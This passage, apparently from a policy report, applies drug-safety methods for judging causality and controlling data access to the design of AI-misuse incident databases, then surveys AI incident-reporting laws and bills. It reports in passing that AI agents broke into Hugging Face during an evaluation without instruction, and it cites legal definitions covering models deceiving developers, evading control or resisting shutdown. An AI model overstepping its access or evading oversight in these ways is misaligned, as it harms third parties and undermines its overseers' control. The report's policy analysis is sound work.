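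The flowchart's developers had agreed with each other more closely. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors reached a kappa of 0.43 on 37 published cases. The Naranjo scale's creators also reported much better agreement with it than without it, but two later studies by other groups found no such advantage. People who design a questionnaire probably share unwritten ideas about how to answer it.

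Assessors disagree most about other possible causes. Mouton and colleagues found that doctors and pharmacists answered the question about underlying disease differently, as the Naranjo scale's creators had also found. Some assessors also leaned towards the same verdict whichever method they used, one towards "probable" and another towards "unlikely". Seniority may not help. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2007 study in which five senior experts judged 31 cases and agreed little better than chance (kappa 0.05).

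A questionnaire written for one kind of harm may work better than a general one. When two reviewers judged 225 suspected liver injuries in Spain, they agreed on 45% of cases using the general Naranjo scale and 72% using a scale designed for the liver. By analogy, a misuse database might need separate questions for fraud, intrusions and fake images.

Mouton and colleagues describe a verdict as expressing the assessor's uncertainty about the evidence, not a property of the reaction. If two assessors disagree, readers may learn more from seeing both verdicts than from a compromise.

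### Language models as assessors

The FDA received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, so researchers have tested whether language models could do some of this work:

| Test | Models | Material | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 150 reports on COVID-19 vaccines | 34% |
| 2026 | A small model trained on medical text | 150 FDA reports | 63% |
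| July 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 100 FDA reports | 45%, or 72% after tuning |
| October 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 FDA reports | 79% |

The first test used a WHO method for vaccines and the others used the Naranjo scale, so the percentages don't show steady progress. The 72% is also a high estimate, because Heckmann and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its answers are, using the experts' answers to the same cases. The result doesn't show how well the model would do on new cases.

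The experts gave no points for timing in 99% of the 723 reports because the dates were missing. But GPT-5.2 often gave the full two points because it inferred from context that the timing was plausible. A model that assesses misuse could make the same kind of error by concluding that a scam email came from a chatbot because it is well written.

The October test in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) divided the work among four AI agents, which searched the literature, checked drug labels, looked for objective evidence and reasoned about the case. But a junior human assessor read the agents' explanations and assigned the scores, so the 79% is the result for a person working with AI. One report also supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. Agreement was weakest on other possible causes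 (kappa 0.27).

Newer models may reason better about the evidence, but they can't recover a date that nobody recorded. Lopez and colleagues note that FDA reports also often lack information about what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug.

### What happened to VAERS

Unassessed reports can be misused when the public can read them, as happened with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). US health agencies use VAERS to look for possible risks of vaccines. *Vaccine hesitancy* explains that anyone can submit a report, even without being sure that the vaccine caused the illness. Anyone can also read the reports. In *Federal VAERS database is a critical tool for researchers*, Settles (2021) found that people often used these unverified reports to support false claims about vaccine safety.

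In April 2021, the website Natural News reported that a two-year-old had died after a second dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in late February. Goldin, Gregory and McDonald use this example in *How a well-meaning U.S. government database fuels dangerous vaccine misinformation*. The dates should have raised doubts, because no COVID-19 vaccine was authorized in the United States for anyone under 16 in February, and Pfizer didn't start its trial in children under 12 until March.

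People have also turned reports into alarming statistics. Petousis-Harris, in *VAERS misuse*, discusses a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused a "112,000% increase in brain clots". That would mean about 1,121 reports for each one in the comparison group, but publicity and exposure also affect such counts. The claim was made even though VAERS carries a prominent warning that it can't prove cause.

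Officials have also drawn strong conclusions from such reports. In November 2025, Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's chief vaccine regulator, told staff in a memo that at least ten children had died because of COVID-19 vaccination. FDA staff had reviewed 96 reported deaths, which is much better than counting reports. But the memo called deaths "related" to vaccination if staff had judged the link likely, probable or merely possible. Under the WHO-UMC criteria, "possible" includes a death that another disease could explain. The memo didn't describe the individual cases, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of the ten were rated only "possible".

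VAERS staff do remove clearly fraudulent reports, according to Medical Xpress (2021). James Laidler, an anesthesiologist, once tested VAERS by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The report was accepted, but someone from VAERS later contacted him and removed it with his permission. False reports that sound plausible are much harder to spot.

VAERS has also revealed real dangers. In 1999, 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants led officials to suspend use of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. Further research confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. In 2021, VAERS reports helped show that some COVID-19 vaccines could in rare cases inflame the heart muscle. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* used the database to compare this risk across ages and vaccines, but acknowledged that VAERS alone can't establish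 cause.

These successes are a good argument for letting anyone submit a report, but a weaker one for letting everyone read the reports, since officials could have found both dangers in a closed database. Public access mainly helps outside researchers, who can analyze the reports themselves and check whether officials have missed something.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that a 2024 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* proposed renaming VAERS to make it harder to misuse. The current name suggests that vaccines caused the reported events. The name "AI Incident Database" may similarly lead readers to assume that AI caused every incident in it.

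### Three questions about misuse

An assessor of a misuse case should answer three questions separately:

| Question | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the offender use AI? | Account logs, or files on the offender's computer | The victim's impression, or the style of a message |
| Which system? | A log containing the same text, image or audio | A label in the file, which an offender can remove or fake |
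| Did AI make the harm likelier or worse? | A fair comparison with similar attempts made without AI | A change after a company banned the account |

The answers can differ widely. An image file may clearly show that AI made a fake nude but contain no clue about which app did it. A company's log may prove that a fraudster asked its chatbot for help, but only after the victim had paid.

Timing matters, as it does with a drug. If a log contains a scam email, the assessor should check that the chatbot produced it before the victim received it, because someone may have pasted the email into the chatbot afterwards to ask whether it was a scam.

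To explain an incident involving an AI agent, investigators mainly need logs of all the system's inputs and outputs, the exact model and version, and details of the tools the agent could use, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). Public incident databases contain almost none of this. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies include the less sensitive parts in incident reports and keep the rest for investigators.

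AI companies don't keep logs indefinitely. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some approved business customers, Anthropic and OpenAI normally stored nothing. If the police took two months to connect a fraud with an AI service, the evidence might already be gone.

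Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database or work closely with it, argue that some uncertainty is unavoidable. They distinguish information that is "unavailable" to editors, such as a company's private log, from information that is "unattainable", such as a destroyed log. Better access can solve only the first problem. They class cause as unattainable, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. They still think databases should record such incidents, because aviation and cybersecurity record theirs despite uncertainty.

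### Why a ban is weaker evidence than stopping a drug

If a fraud continues after the fraudster is banned from an AI model, AI may still have been essential to it, because the fraudster can open a new account, switch to another company's model or run an open model on their own computer. OpenAI has described an influence operation that used models from more than one company. A patient's body, by contrast, doesn't replace a drug she stops taking.

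The opposite result, where the harm stops after a ban, is also hard to interpret. A fraudster who loses an account may stop because they fear the police are close, even if AI had contributed little. The ban may also coincide with a bank freezing the fraudster's money.

An assessor can learn more by looking at how the fraud changed as the gang lost and regained access to the AI. Suppose a gang sent fluent, personal messages in five languages, then clumsy messages in one language for the two weeks after a ban. If the fluent messages returned the day the gang opened a new account, this would resemble a rash returning when a patient restarts a drug. Nobody could run this test on purpose, because restoring a criminal's access would put more victims at risk.

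A service outage would sometimes be better evidence than a ban, because it affects all of a company's users at once and doesn't warn any offender that somebody is watching. If a certain kind of scam became less common during several outages and more common again afterwards, the service was probably contributing to it. But if offenders could easily switch to another service for a few hours, the number of scams might not change.

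### A phishing case

In a hypothetical case, an attacker poses as a housing charity's payroll office and emails 400 of its employees a link to a fake login page. There, 24 people enter their passwords, and the attacker redirects their salaries. Nine days later, an AI company bans an account whose log contains 380 of the emails. The company's chatbot wrote them the day before they arrived, and each one names the recipient's manager.

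Investigators trace the fake page to a server that the attacker had used a month earlier. That time, the attacker sent one standard email to 400 employees of another charity, and eight entered their passwords. After the ban, more personalized emails from the attacker reached a third charity.

The success rate rose from 2% (8 of 400) to 6% (24 of 400). If the two charities are comparable, the share of the second attack's victims that AI accounts for is:

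(6% − 2%) / 6% = 67%, or 16 of the 24

Even so, the attack would probably have succeeded without AI, though it would have deceived perhaps only a third as many people. If each of the 400 employees had a 2% chance of being deceived by the standard email, the chance that it would have deceived none of them is 0.98^400, or about 0.03%.

Using the WHO-UMC categories, an assessor could reach these verdicts:

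| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attacker use AI? | Certain | The log contains 380 of the emails, written before they arrived |
| Which system? | Certain for the emails, unclassified for the fake page | The log identifies the chatbot, but nobody has found out how the attacker made the page |
| Did AI make it likelier that the attack would claim any victim? | Unlikely | A standard email would almost certainly have deceived somebody |
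| Did AI make the harm worse? | Possible | Three times as many people fell for it, but the two charities may differ |

The last verdict is only "possible" because other explanations are plausible. The housing charity's staff may have had less training, or they may have been expecting a real payroll message that week. The emails sent after the ban don't help determine whether AI contributed, since the attacker could have written them with another service.

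If the housing charity had tested its own staff with a standard phishing email that month, and 2% had entered their passwords, a rating of "probable" would be reasonable. The best evidence would come from an attacker who sent standard emails to a random half of the staff and AI-written ones to the rest. Some fraudsters may well run such tests to improve their success rate, and their files would then contain the results.

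An editor who had only a news article about the same attack would have no log and wouldn't know about the earlier victims, so would reach very different verdicts. If the charity's director told a reporter that the emails "looked like AI", the editor would rate the use of AI "possible" and the other questions "unclassified".

The case also shows a weakness in the AI Incident Database's but-for test, which depends on whether much the same harm would have happened without AI. One editor could decide that it would have, because the attacker would have stolen some salaries anyway, while another could disagree because 16 fewer people might have lost theirs. Asking separately whether AI made the harm more likely or worse avoids this disagreement.

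### Publishing a verdict or only the allegation

The AI Incident Database mostly publishes allegations. Its definition of an incident requires only an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". This lets editors publish before an investigation is complete without claiming more than they know. But the phishing case with the full log and the one with the director's guess could have nearly identical records.

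A graded verdict would help readers tell the two apart, but it may carry more authority than the evidence deserves. Experienced drug assessors know which drug the patient took, yet they disagree about roughly three cases in ten even with the better of the two methods that Mouton and colleagues tested. Misuse editors would have less information and no tested method. The FDA memo shows that officials can also count "possible" cases as "related" when they add up the results.

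A company may also influence the verdict, because it holds the logs and would rather the assessor conclude that its chatbot made little difference. If it shares only the logs that support this conclusion, readers of the published verdict could mistake the company's view for an independent one.

Verdicts can also reinforce each other. The Naranjo scale gives a point for earlier conclusive reports of the same reaction. If editors of a misuse database gave similar weight to earlier allegations, ten weak records about one chatbot could make the eleventh look stronger. Earlier cases should count only if they have good evidence of their own.

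One of the classification schemes that Paeth and colleagues describe is a useful compromise. Annotators mark each finding as "known" or "potential", quote the passage that supports it and give their reasons, so that others can revise the label later. The scheme covers only technical failures, so it excludes most deepfakes, but the same labels would work for misuse.

Databases should probably publish the allegation in every record and add verdicts only when somebody has examined evidence beyond the news coverage. Each of the three questions should have its own verdict, with the date, the type of evidence and any important gaps in it. If two assessors disagree, the record should show both answers. Records without a verdict should say "not assessed", which would at least stop readers from mistaking the absence of a verdict for a finding that AI was responsible.

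## Who can see what in drug-safety databases?

Anyone can read part of the main European and American drug-safety databases, but only regulators can see every report in full. The European Union sorts readers into groups and decides, field by field, what each group may see. The United States gives everyone the same data, and anyone who wants more must file a records request. Both regulators withhold details mainly to protect patients' privacy. Some of their techniques would also work for AI misuse records, but the regulators were never trying to hide criminal methods from people who wanted to use them.

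### Seven groups of readers in Europe

EudraVigilance is the EU's database of suspected side effects. It held 31.2 million reports about nearly 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The reports concern medicines authorized in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

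A report can have 272 fields, from the name of the medicine to the reporter's street address. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2025) decides who may see each one. Its rules create several *access tiers*, each defined by a group of readers, the fields they may see and the conditions they accept. In April 2025, the EMA added a seventh group, the sponsors of clinical trials, in a revision prompted by a data-protection audit. Its web page *Access to EudraVigilance data* still describes the earlier six.

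| Readers | Fields they can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators in the EEA, the European Commission and the EMA | 272 | Authorized staff only |
| Doctors and the public | 53 | None |
| Companies that sell medicines | 228, or 230 with the written account of the case | Registration, plus a formal request and a signed undertaking for the written account |
| Academics in the EEA | 226 | A research request and a signed undertaking |
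| The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the WHO | 134 | An agreement with the EMA |
| Regulators outside the EEA | 134 | A request that meets EU rules on sending data abroad |
| Sponsors of clinical trials | 53 | None for these fields |

Companies and trial sponsors can also see all 272 fields of the reports they submitted. Academics have the same tier of access as companies do when the written account is withheld, but the EMA also removes two comment fields from the copies it prepares for research. The EMA gives the total as 230, but its figures for each part of the report add up to 231.

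The totals say little about which details the EMA protects. A breakdown by subject is more useful:

| Part of the report | All fields | Public | Companies, without the written account | Uppsala centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 96 | 4 | 87 | 16 |
| Medicine | 76 | 23 | 72 | 71 |
| Reaction | 21 | 11 | 21 | 18 |
| Test results | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Written account and comments | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
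| Sender, reporter, case numbers and sources | 59 | 15 | 31 | 29 |

The public sees almost nothing about the patient and none of the free text. It can see whether a reaction came back when the patient took the medicine again, but it lacks other details needed to judge whether the medicine was the cause, such as how long after the first dose the reaction began and the sender's own assessment. Outsiders can therefore count reports of a reaction and look for patterns, but would struggle to judge a single case.

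### How the EMA hides a country

Some of the EMA's rules replace a detail instead of deleting it. Suppose Malta's regulator sends in a report about a woman with a rare disease. If 2,000 people in the EEA take her medicine but only four live in Malta, a reader who learned the country could probably work out who she was. (These numbers are invented.)

Other fields could reveal the country even if the EMA deleted it. Each case has a worldwide number that stays with it as organizations pass it on, and the number often contains a country code or an abbreviation of the sender's name. On the public website, the EMA replaces it with a local number that has no meaning outside EudraVigilance. The sender's name would also point to Malta, so the public sees only "EEA Regulator". The country appears as "EEA" or "non-EEA", and the patient's age as an age group. The EMA also leaves out the brand names of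 medicines that national regulators authorized, some of which a company may sell in only one country.

Companies that log in to the secure system still see the worldwide number, because it helps them find duplicates in their own files. Redacting it makes matching reports harder for outsiders.

Free text is harder to control, since a doctor can mention a village or a relative's job anywhere in a comment. The EMA removed the two comment fields from research data in 2025 because they occasionally contained personal details. That July, it also published a masking guideline, described in its *Updates on EV*, that tells senders to hide or omit certain personal data before submitting a report. Masking prevents those details from leaking from the database, but it also prevents regulators from using them.

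### What companies and academics sign

A company that wants the written accounts must justify its request by confirming that it has already taken the first steps in investigating a possible side effect, or that a formal safety review requires the accounts. The people who will read them then sign an undertaking to use the data only for that purpose, keep it secure and confidential, and report any breach at once. They also agree not to try to identify or contact patients, and not to pass the data to anyone else unless the law requires it.

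Academics apply with a proposal of up to 1,500 words that covers the research question, the method, the expected benefit to public health, and how the team will check for personal data before publishing. The person responsible for the data gives the EMA their date of birth and passport or identity card number, and every team member signs. The academics make similar promises and must also destroy the data after a period they set in advance.

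The EMA doesn't judge whether the research is sound. It asks for a copy of any article at least five business days before publication, but only for information, so it can't use the agreement to block findings it dislikes. Advance notice without a veto is a good rule for any database whose operator might be embarrassed by what researchers find.

Enforcement looks weaker. The penalty named in the undertakings is loss of access, although data-protection law also applies. The EMA does check who still needs an account, which matters because the system has 20,331 registered company users. In March and September 2025, each organization had to confirm its users' roles, and the EMA revoked any role that nobody had confirmed within a month.

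Wider company access has led to few discoveries. In a pilot from February 2018 to December 2025, some companies monitored EudraVigilance for selected medicines and told regulators about possible new side effects. Regulators received 61 of these notices, considered 13 valid and confirmed one. In 2025 alone, the EMA's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, all validated by the EMA or national regulators, and 85% of them drew partly on EudraVigilance data. The comparison is a little unfair to companies because they can also raise concerns in their regular safety reports. Still, those with full access seem to detect most of the signals. The case for giving others access depends more on their ability to study the data independently and check the regulators' work.

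### Daily publication in the United States

The FDA has no such groups for its public data. Its recent changes have focused on speed and convenience. In August 2025, it began publishing new adverse event reports daily instead of quarterly, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025). In March 2026, it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace FAERS, its older drug database.

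Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026), consultants to device manufacturers, explain in *Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System* that AEMS is FAERS, renamed after the FDA added vaccine reports and moved to real-time processing. The FDA had been handling about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, at a cost of about $37 million, and expects merging them to save $120 million over five years.

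Readers can get the data in three ways:

| Route | What it provides | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public dashboard | Searches of reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and other products | Users must first accept a warning about the data's limits |
| Raw files | Patient details, medicines, reactions, outcomes and type of source | The FDA posts them quarterly, and readers need database software |
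| Freedom of Information Act request | A summary for one product, or individual case reports | The reader must write to the FDA, and list the case numbers to get individual reports |

The FDA updates the dashboard daily but still releases the raw files quarterly. It posted the file for January to March 2026 on 28 April. Most casual readers used to be unable to search the raw files, because someone had to build a database from them first. An AI coding agent can now build one for anyone, so the operators of a misuse database shouldn't treat an awkward format as protection.

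The vaccine reports come from VAERS, which the FDA still runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. AEMS displays them, but the VAERS website and the way people submit reports haven't changed, according to Chen's *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026).

The FDA also planned to move medical device reports into AEMS by the end of May 2026. They were in a separate database, MAUDE, where a search returned at most 500 records and covered only the previous ten years. On 7 May, Boldrick and Fitzgerald were still waiting for the move. Chen wrote on 4 June that it had taken place. It probably had, but Chen's guide is weak evidence because it is unofficial and its dates closely follow the FDA's original schedule. A separate FDA data service, openFDA, was still updating its own feed of device reports in September, but it could have done so whether or not the move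 had happened.

Faster publication lets outsiders notice a cluster of reports at the same time as officials, but it also lets them read reports before anyone has assessed them. Chen quotes Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, who warns that "adverse event reporting should not be a crowdsourcing proposition". The FDA addresses this risk with the compulsory warning on the dashboard, which Chen sees as a response to the misreading of VAERS. The warning may help careless readers, but it won't stop anyone who intends to mislead others, and a screenshot of the results can leave it out.

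### VigiBase and the value of individual reports

VigiBase, the WHO's global database, is much less open to the public. Its public website, VigiAccess, gives only totals for each medicine, broken down by type of reaction, region, age group, sex and year, while regulators in the WHO's program can search individual reports. The EMA forwarded 658,743 reports to VigiBase in 2025, without test results or written accounts.

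The Maltese patient's case would therefore have its own entry on the EMA's public website, with up to 53 fields, while in VigiAccess it would only add one to several totals. Totals protect her privacy better, but outsiders couldn't tell from them whether any of the cases were duplicates or whether one sender had supplied most of them.

Outsiders likewise could not detect Amazon's false matches from the CyberTipline's published totals. Even a short public entry for each report, giving the type of sender and whether anyone had checked the file, would have made the error easier to find.

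### The device reports that the public couldn't see

For decades, the FDA let some medical device manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets of incidents instead of a separate report for each one. This practice, called alternative summary reporting, kept whole groups of reports out of the FDA's public device database. According to Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, the program concealed severe injuries and kept the public from understanding the devices' risks.

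The FDA had the spreadsheets, but patients, surgeons and independent researchers who relied on MAUDE did not, and they could not tell from a search how much was missing. A public database with hidden gaps can be worse than none. Suppose device A has 1,000 incidents, 980 of them recorded only in the spreadsheets, and device B has 100, all of them public. A surgeon comparing the two would find 20 reports for A and 100 for B, and might choose A as the safer device, although it has ten times as many incidents.

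In 2019, the FDA closed its summary reporting program and released millions of reports received since 1999 (Citeline, *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*). It is hard to know how many patients the secrecy harmed, because earlier publication would have protected them only if somebody had noticed a pattern in the reports and surgeons had then chosen different devices.

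Summary reporting didn't end, however. Kenner describes a study published in *The BMJ* in November 2026, which found that the FDA had continued to allow it through exemptions that it never made public. Manufacturers had come to rely on it more, and the summaries were often of little use:

- 57% described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or how someone had used it.
- 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem.
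- 11% wrongly stated that they covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

These figures don't show that manufacturers meant to hide anything. Some may not have known what went wrong, and there is a reasonable argument for bundling many reports of a well-understood problem. But a bundled report must include the correct number of events to be useful, and readers need to know about an exemption to account for it.

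AI companies may well ask for similar treatment. A voice-cloning service that closes thousands of scam accounts a month won't want to write a separate report on each, and a government might want to withhold records of serious attacks entirely. Either request could be reasonable. The FDA's experience suggests that the database operator should at least publish the rule for withholding records, who benefits from it and how many incidents it covers. A quarterly total would give the number of incidents without marking particular records as secret.

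### What carries over to misuse

The EMA states that both undertakings are mainly meant to protect personal data. Protecting commercial interests is a smaller part of its policy, although device makers clearly benefited from the FDA's closed files. In both cases, the withheld information concerns a particular patient or company. Knowing that a statin can damage muscles rarely helps anyone hurt people, so the EMA can share most details of the medicine while withholding the patient's identity.

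The Uppsala centre receives 71 of the 76 fields about the medicine but only 16 of the 96 about the patient. An AI misuse database that followed this European pattern would protect victims but expose the methods used against them. In the invented bail fraud, the nearest equivalent to the medicine is the cloning service and the way the fraudster used it. The database would therefore withhold the mother's age and town but share the service's name, the script and the trick for getting past the consent check.

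For a misuse database, the EMA's method of hiding a country's identity is a more useful model than its list of fields. The EMA first decides which fact to hide, then looks for every field that could reveal it. If the staff of a misuse database withhold the name of the cloning service, they also have to check the linked articles, any screenshots, and a case number that might begin with the company's initials. They can replace the name with "a voice-cloning service", just as the EMA writes "EEA Regulator". This won't help if newspapers have already named the company, but it will help with incidents reported to the database in confidence.

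The EMA's restriction on written accounts would also work well for AI misuse databases. A free-text account of a fraud is likely to contain details that identify the victim and steps that another fraudster could copy, a risk the EMA didn't need to consider. Keeping the account out of the public tier protects against both identification and copying.

The EMA gives people who request data the same fields it already publishes for their user group. Without a similar rule for an AI misuse database, an attacker could request the details that its website leaves out. The risk is greater in the United States, where anyone can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency holding misuse records might be able to refuse under one of the law's exemptions, such as the one for law-enforcement techniques, but it would be unwise to collect misuse methods that work before its lawyers had determined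 whether an exemption applies.

The undertakings transfer less well. A university researcher who breaks one risks losing access, a job and a reputation. A fraudster who has stolen the researcher's password risks none of these, and loss of access is no punishment for somebody who has already copied the file. Promises also offer less protection as the number of readers grows. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a method in a year, through carelessness, theft or intent, and that these chances are independent. With 50 readers, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.5%. With 20,331, the number of company users registered for EudraVigilance, it is:

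1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,331 = about 87%

A leak of patient data is serious, but it mainly harms the people in the reports, whereas a leaked misuse method can help any fraudster who gets a copy, for as long as the method works. A misuse database would therefore need to show methods to far fewer people than can read the written accounts in EudraVigilance, and to examine why each reader wanted them. The EMA checks the identity of academics who request data and asks why they want it, but its review is mainly meant to prepare the right data and protect privacy.

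The EMA's tiers of access depend on the reader and the field, not on the age of the report, which makes sense because a patient may want privacy for life. But a method of misuse may need protection only until companies have fixed the weakness, so a misuse database would also need rules for releasing some fields later. The FDA's daily publication would be a poor model for those fields.

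## Who may see AI incident reports now, and how could a misuse record be divided?

Government officials can read the incident reports that AI companies must file by law, but the public gets at most a yearly summary without names. These laws mainly cover disasters, so they leave out the bail fraud and most of the other misuse in the public databases. Anyone who wants to share records of ordinary misuse more widely has to decide who should see each field.

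### What the laws require

| Law | Who must report | What they report | To whom, and how fast | What the law has officials publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National regulators, normally within 15 days | Nothing |
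| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Yearly summary from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Yearly summary from January 2028 |

The EU's definition is the broadest. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" could cover misuse, such as a chatbot helping a murderer plan an attack. But only two groups of companies must report incidents. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and Article 73 to uses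 that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A voice-cloning service would normally be in neither group.

SB 53 sets a much higher bar. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
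- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with "no meaningful human oversight".

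Human misuse therefore counts mainly when somebody uses a model to make such a weapon, or steals its weights and people get hurt. Fraud counts only if the AI runs it unsupervised and the losses are enormous. At a loss of $9,000 per family, the bail fraudster's AI would have to deceive more than 111,000 families in a single incident to qualify. The espionage campaign Anthropic described in November 2025 would probably not count either, because people made some of the important decisions and nobody reported damage on that scale.

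Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where members of the public can also report in confidence. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the governor, legislators and other agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will be anonymized, so the public won't learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025).

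New York's law takes effect on the day that summary is due. It uses nearly the same definitions, so it covers misuse to about the same extent. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the 72-hour deadline as a marked difference from California's law. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

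California's reporting threshold left out an early incident of a kind that many people expected the law to cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Nobody had told them to, so this was not misuse. The state said that the break-in did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California still needed to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents.

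### Two bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in June 2026 take opposite approaches. The U.S. House's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026) would create a voluntary program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its sponsor, Deborah Ross, soon offered a revised version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which would set up a national database of AI "flaws".

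A flaw is a weakness that lets somebody violate a system's safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. That would include the trick for getting past the cloning service's consent check but not the call to the mother. The revised bill mentions "misuse" only as one of nine terms to define. For incidents, the institute would only bring people together to consider whether voluntary tracking is useful and worth the cost. The database could therefore fill with the details most useful to attackers and contain few of the harms researchers want to study. The bill leaves the question of when to publish a flaw to later discussion.

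The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require some AI developers to report certain events within seven days, with fines of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. It would apply to developers of models that the Secretary of Commerce decides could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Most of the reportable events concern what a model does or could do, such as resisting shutdown or helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Developers would also have to report attempts to steal model weights that had a credible chance of success, and serious near misses that their safeguards did nothing to prevent.

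This would cover more misuse than SB 53 does, though still not ordinary fraud. A company that caught spies using its model to run intrusions might well have to report it as evidence of a dangerous capability, and the report would have to include any suspected attacker.

The public would see none of these reports. The bill exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act and from state disclosure laws, and requires no public summary. It also keeps the reports out of court. A victim could still sue using facts obtained independently, but the secrecy would make it harder to know there was anything to look for. Governments couldn't use a report to regulate the company or take action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger.

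Both bills were far from becoming law when last reported. LegiScan's page on the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists H.R. 9477 as being in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no amendments. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### What companies share with each other

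AI companies also exchange some information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes an agreement under which members share information about weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement covers only threats to national security and public safety, so the bail fraud would be too small to qualify. A voice-cloning company outside the forum would also receive no warning through it.

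In 2024 MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, launched a more open scheme called AI Incident Sharing. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE considers organizations that do so for membership of a group that receives protected, anonymized data. The scheme mainly covers AI systems that organizations operate themselves, so it is better suited to a bank reporting an attack on its own chatbot than to one reporting that a customer was targeted with a cloned voice.

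These arrangements can get a warning to people who can fix a weakness without revealing it to attackers. But outsiders can't check whether members share what they find or whether the warnings lead to fixes. The Future of Life Institute found that the details of how companies implement and use the forum's agreement were unclear. Each year, both bodies could publish how many warnings members sent, how many recipients acted on them, and how long fixes typically took, without revealing any weakness.

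### Choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and sets out seven choices that any system has to make. The last column applies them to cloned-voice fraud, as one possible design:

| Choice | Options | For cloned-voice fraud |
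|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn from incidents, or hold companies accountable | Learn |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, companies, employees, third parties, governments | Victims, banks and cloning services report to an independent body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety, with security for the consent check |
| How far the danger developed | Hazard (a flaw), situation (people are exposed to it), near miss, or harm | Near misses and harm |
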